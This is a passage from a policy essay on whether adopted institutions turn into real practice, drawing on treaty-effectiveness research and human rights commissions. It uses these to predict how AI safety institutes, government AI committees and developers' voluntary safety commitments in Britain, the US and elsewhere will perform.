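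Where practice followed adoption, someone could usually impose consequences for inaction. In Hong Kong, Peru and India, the pressure came from protesters, people who took complaints to the ombudsman, and villagers who went to court, respectively. Tax havens faced the threat of a blacklist from abroad, though presumably hardly anyone there was campaigning for better identity checks on shell companies. Foreign pressure can apparently substitute for domestic demand if it threatens something a country depends on.

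Measuring practice seems to help mainly when a bad result has consequences. The Financial Action Task Force grades countries' laws and results separately, but most countries still fail on results because it can threaten only a few at a time. Difficult work requires technical capacity, but having the capacity doesn't ensure that anyone does the work. For example, American company-formation firms that didn't ask customers for a passport could easily have done so.

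Time alone does little to turn adoption into practice. Many science councils were still idle after ten years or more. In 2010 the World Health Organization's members adopted a voluntary code to stop rich countries from draining poor ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined the code's effects in four high-income countries. Both eleven months and four years after adoption, most of the officials and experts interviewed reported that the code had caused no significant change. Human rights commissions did improve after about five years, but they had staff who could learn the job and gain supporters.

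Three cases do not fit this pattern. Indonesia's anticorruption commission had public support, strong powers, skilled investigators and 17 years of experience, but parliament cut its powers because the commission had become good at catching politicians. President Suharto's human rights commission met almost none of the six conditions when he created it, yet its members began to do some of the work. Britain's AI institute has no power over developers and is only three years old, yet it tests advanced models. The British government's desire to know what the models could do may explain this better than any of the conditions in the table.

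Eight cases cannot show which condition matters most. Even if each of the six conditions were only present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight. Separating the conditions requires a larger sample, and the largest available concerns treaties.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether international treaties achieve their aims. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically.

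The researchers recorded whether each treaty had an enforcement mechanism, meaning a court, committee or other legal authority that could impose a specific penalty. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers by field.

| Field | Treaties with enforcement | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 9 of 20 | In the intended direction |
| Environment | 2 of 5 | None measurable |
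| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 0 of 28 | None measurable in any of the four |

In the summary for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend enforcement as the only design choice that seems to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures were not associated with better results. They conclude that future treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

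That advice may be right, but it rests on little evidence. Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had enforcement, and both were environmental. Those two could have done better because of something else they shared, such as a pollutant that was cheap to replace. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that a trading partner can retaliate on its own by raising tariffs again, as in the model by Downs and colleagues. Another is that governments may mostly sign trade agreements they already want to keep.

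Weaknesses in the individual studies also affect the review's results. It found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including worse human rights ratings. But those ratings may be affected by the problem Fariss identified, that monitors became stricter while more states ratified. To combine outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A large study of a small effect can therefore have the same z-statistic as a small study of a large effect, so the combined figures are better evidence of whether treaties had an effect than of how large it was.

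Two other findings bear on AI. Treaties negotiated among a few countries tended to do better than those negotiated among a hundred or more, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Studies also found larger effects when they measured them right after signing rather than after a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the publicity and contact between officials during negotiations may change governments' conduct more than the law does later. But the same result would appear if governments had changed their conduct for some other reason just before signing.

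### Did the treaty change anything, or only attract the willing?

States choose whether to sign treaties, so signatories may behave differently because of the treaty or because of whatever led them to sign it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compares this selection problem to a study that lets people choose whether to take a drug, then compares their health with everyone else's. If mostly sick people take the drug, it will look harmful even if it works.

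Her example was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for things such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries restricted these payments in 26 percent of the years after they had accepted Article VIII and in 76 percent of the years when they had not. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that, after controlling for measurable differences such as growth and reserves, accepting it made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

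But the countries had changed before they signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. During those four years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. Fund staff encouraged this order by usually pressing a country to remove its restrictions first and bringing up Article VIII once it had mostly done so. Von Stein's statistical model allowed for unmeasured causes, such as a new finance minister who believed in open markets. She concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain states.

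Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise later, when keeping it becomes inconvenient. A country that removes restrictions so that it can sign has also changed because of the treaty. They put the new estimate at 13 points, about half the original 27, and argued that most of the reduction came not from correcting for selection but from other modelling choices, particularly how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. When they ran the same model without the selection correction, the estimate was still only 16 points.

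They then matched each new signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar record on restrictions, trade, income and other measures. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 points less likely to have restrictions. That is close to the original result, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so it also includes the 13 points they were disputing. Matching also cannot correct for unmeasured differences. The treaty probably had some effect, but the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other countries greatly overstates it.

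The same problem affects almost any comparison between countries or companies that adopt AI safety institutions and those that don't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before they promised at Seoul to publish them, and Britain founded its institute because ministers were already worried. The best evidence therefore comes from changes that have little to do with an adopter's wishes, such as the frameworks that the six companies published just before the Paris summit.

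The White House may have accidentally created another natural experiment in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute. Its stated reason was the companies' nationality, which is unrelated to how safe each model was. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws outsiders found after release in those models and in models the institute had tested beforehand. With so few models, only a very large difference would be informative, and American agencies may have caught some of the flaws before release.

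### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An AI institute in Kenya has no authority over a company in California, whereas Kenya's environment ministry can inspect a factory in Kenya. Most countries that adopt AI strategies or institutes have no frontier developer, and the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* notes that institutions in a handful of countries develop, evaluate and govern many of the most influential models. An institute elsewhere can still influence how its own country's ministries, banks and hospitals choose and use those models, so its failure to change the models themselves does not make it a sham.

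The countries that do host developers have strong reasons of their own to act, and also reasons not to. The United States stopped the release of two Anthropic models in June 2026 because officials feared cyberattacks. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. A run of such incidents probably explains this requirement better than any international commitment does. The same government also wants its companies to stay ahead of China's. An AI institute in a host country may therefore get credit for caution the government would have shown anyway, or blame for a decision that national leaders made for commercial reasons.

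A government has less reason to want an AI institute to fail than it does a human rights commission, because the commission investigates the government that funds it, while the institute mostly examines private companies. Environmental agencies and money-laundering rules are closer parallels because they also mainly target companies. But frontier developers are few and valuable to their host governments, which gives them more influence than any single firm that set up shell companies had. Committees that oversee ministries' own use of AI are much more like human rights commissions.

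Speed is probably the largest difference. Britain's institute will be five years old in November 2028, and developers will have released several more generations of models by then. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute warned Burnham, the prime minister, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute thought capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but was highly uncertain. Burnham told Parliament that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

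The five-year lag may not apply to everything an institute does. Human rights commissions had to change how police officers and soldiers behaved across a country, while OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Institutes can get quick results when the remedy is a change to software, but they will probably wait as long as earlier institutions did when it is a new law or a regulator with trained staff.

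A company could follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, which would be means-ends decoupling. The institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### What to expect from committees

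AI committees that can only advise will probably meet, publish and run training programmes, but rarely change which AI systems ministries buy or how they use them. These committees share most of the weaknesses of the science councils. A committee should do better if it controls money or can block a purchase, and if journalists or citizens' groups are watching.

Researchers could test this prediction by listing the advisory committees that existed at the end of 2025 and checking five years later whether each had led a ministry to cancel or substantially alter an AI system. If more than a quarter had done so, the prediction would be too pessimistic. It would also be wrong if committees with a budget or a veto were no more likely to have done so than the others. Counting meetings or reports would not test either part of the prediction.

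Britain will provide an early case. On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair himself (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Unlike most of the science councils, this committee has strong political support for now, and a prime minister can make departments act. It should change how departments use AI and protect themselves against it while Burnham attends, and lose much of its influence if he starts sending a deputy. If it keeps changing departments' decisions under a prime minister with little interest in AI, formal rank matters more than the record of the science councils suggests.

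### What to expect from institutes

Institutes that get access to models before release will probably keep finding flaws, and developers will probably keep fixing the ones that are easy to fix, but developers will rarely delay an important release just because an institute objects. Wählisch warns that Germany's institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing unless the government decides in advance which authority can demand a remedy. No British authority has that power. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he has not announced any requirement that they accept it.

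This prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, two or more leading developers had each held back a major model for at least a month because of an institute's findings, without a law or official order requiring it. The evidence would have to include the institute's own account, since a company might attribute a delay to safety when it had another cause. The prediction would be too optimistic if companies and institutes searched the same models separately and the companies had already found nearly every flaw the institutes found, because early access would then be adding very little.

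Access will probably last only as long as a developer's home government permits it. If the US government again asked OpenAI or Anthropic to stop giving Britain early access and the company continued anyway, that would show a stronger commitment to outside testing than the two companies' conduct in September suggested.

Institutes without early access should have almost no effect on developers before release. They can still test public versions in local languages, warn their governments about new risks, and help set standards for the AI systems that public bodies buy. Those standards give an institute some influence even over foreign developers, because they want to sell to governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar role for Britain's institute, which could help decide what a company must be able to do before it may check AI systems used in critical infrastructure. The national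 accreditation service would then certify companies that met the standard.

If a purchasing rule of this kind exists, public bodies should be rejecting or changing some AI products within about three years. The prediction fails if they still buy the same products on the same terms. In countries without such a rule, the institute may produce good research that few officials use. That expectation could be wrong if, for example, developers regularly corrected faults in a language such as Swahili after an institute without early access reported them, but left similar faults in languages that no institute had tested.

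### What to expect from companies' promises

Companies will mostly keep promises that are specific, easy to keep and easy to check, such as publishing a document by a certain date. Several have already rewritten harder promises before keeping them meant giving up something valuable, and companies will probably continue to do this, especially with promises to stop developing a model.

The clearest evidence against this prediction would be a company stopping work on a commercially important model because the model had crossed a threshold in the company's published framework, while a rival with a similar model continued. The company would need to have set the threshold before it knew the test results. One such case would show that a company can keep a voluntary promise under pressure, and several would mean the prediction was wrong.

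Law should change developers' practice where it sets both the threshold and the penalty. California's law leaves the thresholds to developers, so it should improve honesty and paperwork more than it raises standards. European law can do more, because a developer that ignores it risks fines and losing access to a large market. Trade treaties also reward compliance with market access, which may be partly why they work. If the European Commission uses its powers, companies that never signed the Seoul commitments should improve about as much as those that did. If only the signatories improve, either the commitments mattered more than this prediction assumes or the signatories were more willing from the start. Their records from before May 2024 would help distinguish between these explanations.

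Burnham also wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would include checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks, and he told Parliament that these experts might work inside the companies. The G20 is much smaller than the UN, which the pooled evidence suggests is an advantage. It also includes the United States and China, which probably helps because developers are based there. But Burnham has not proposed any penalty for breaking the compact. Without one, most members will probably sign, and most of the compliance will probably come from companies that already accept outside evaluators. The compact will have done better than that if, within two years of signing, developers that previously refused independent experts let them in and allow them to publish their findings.
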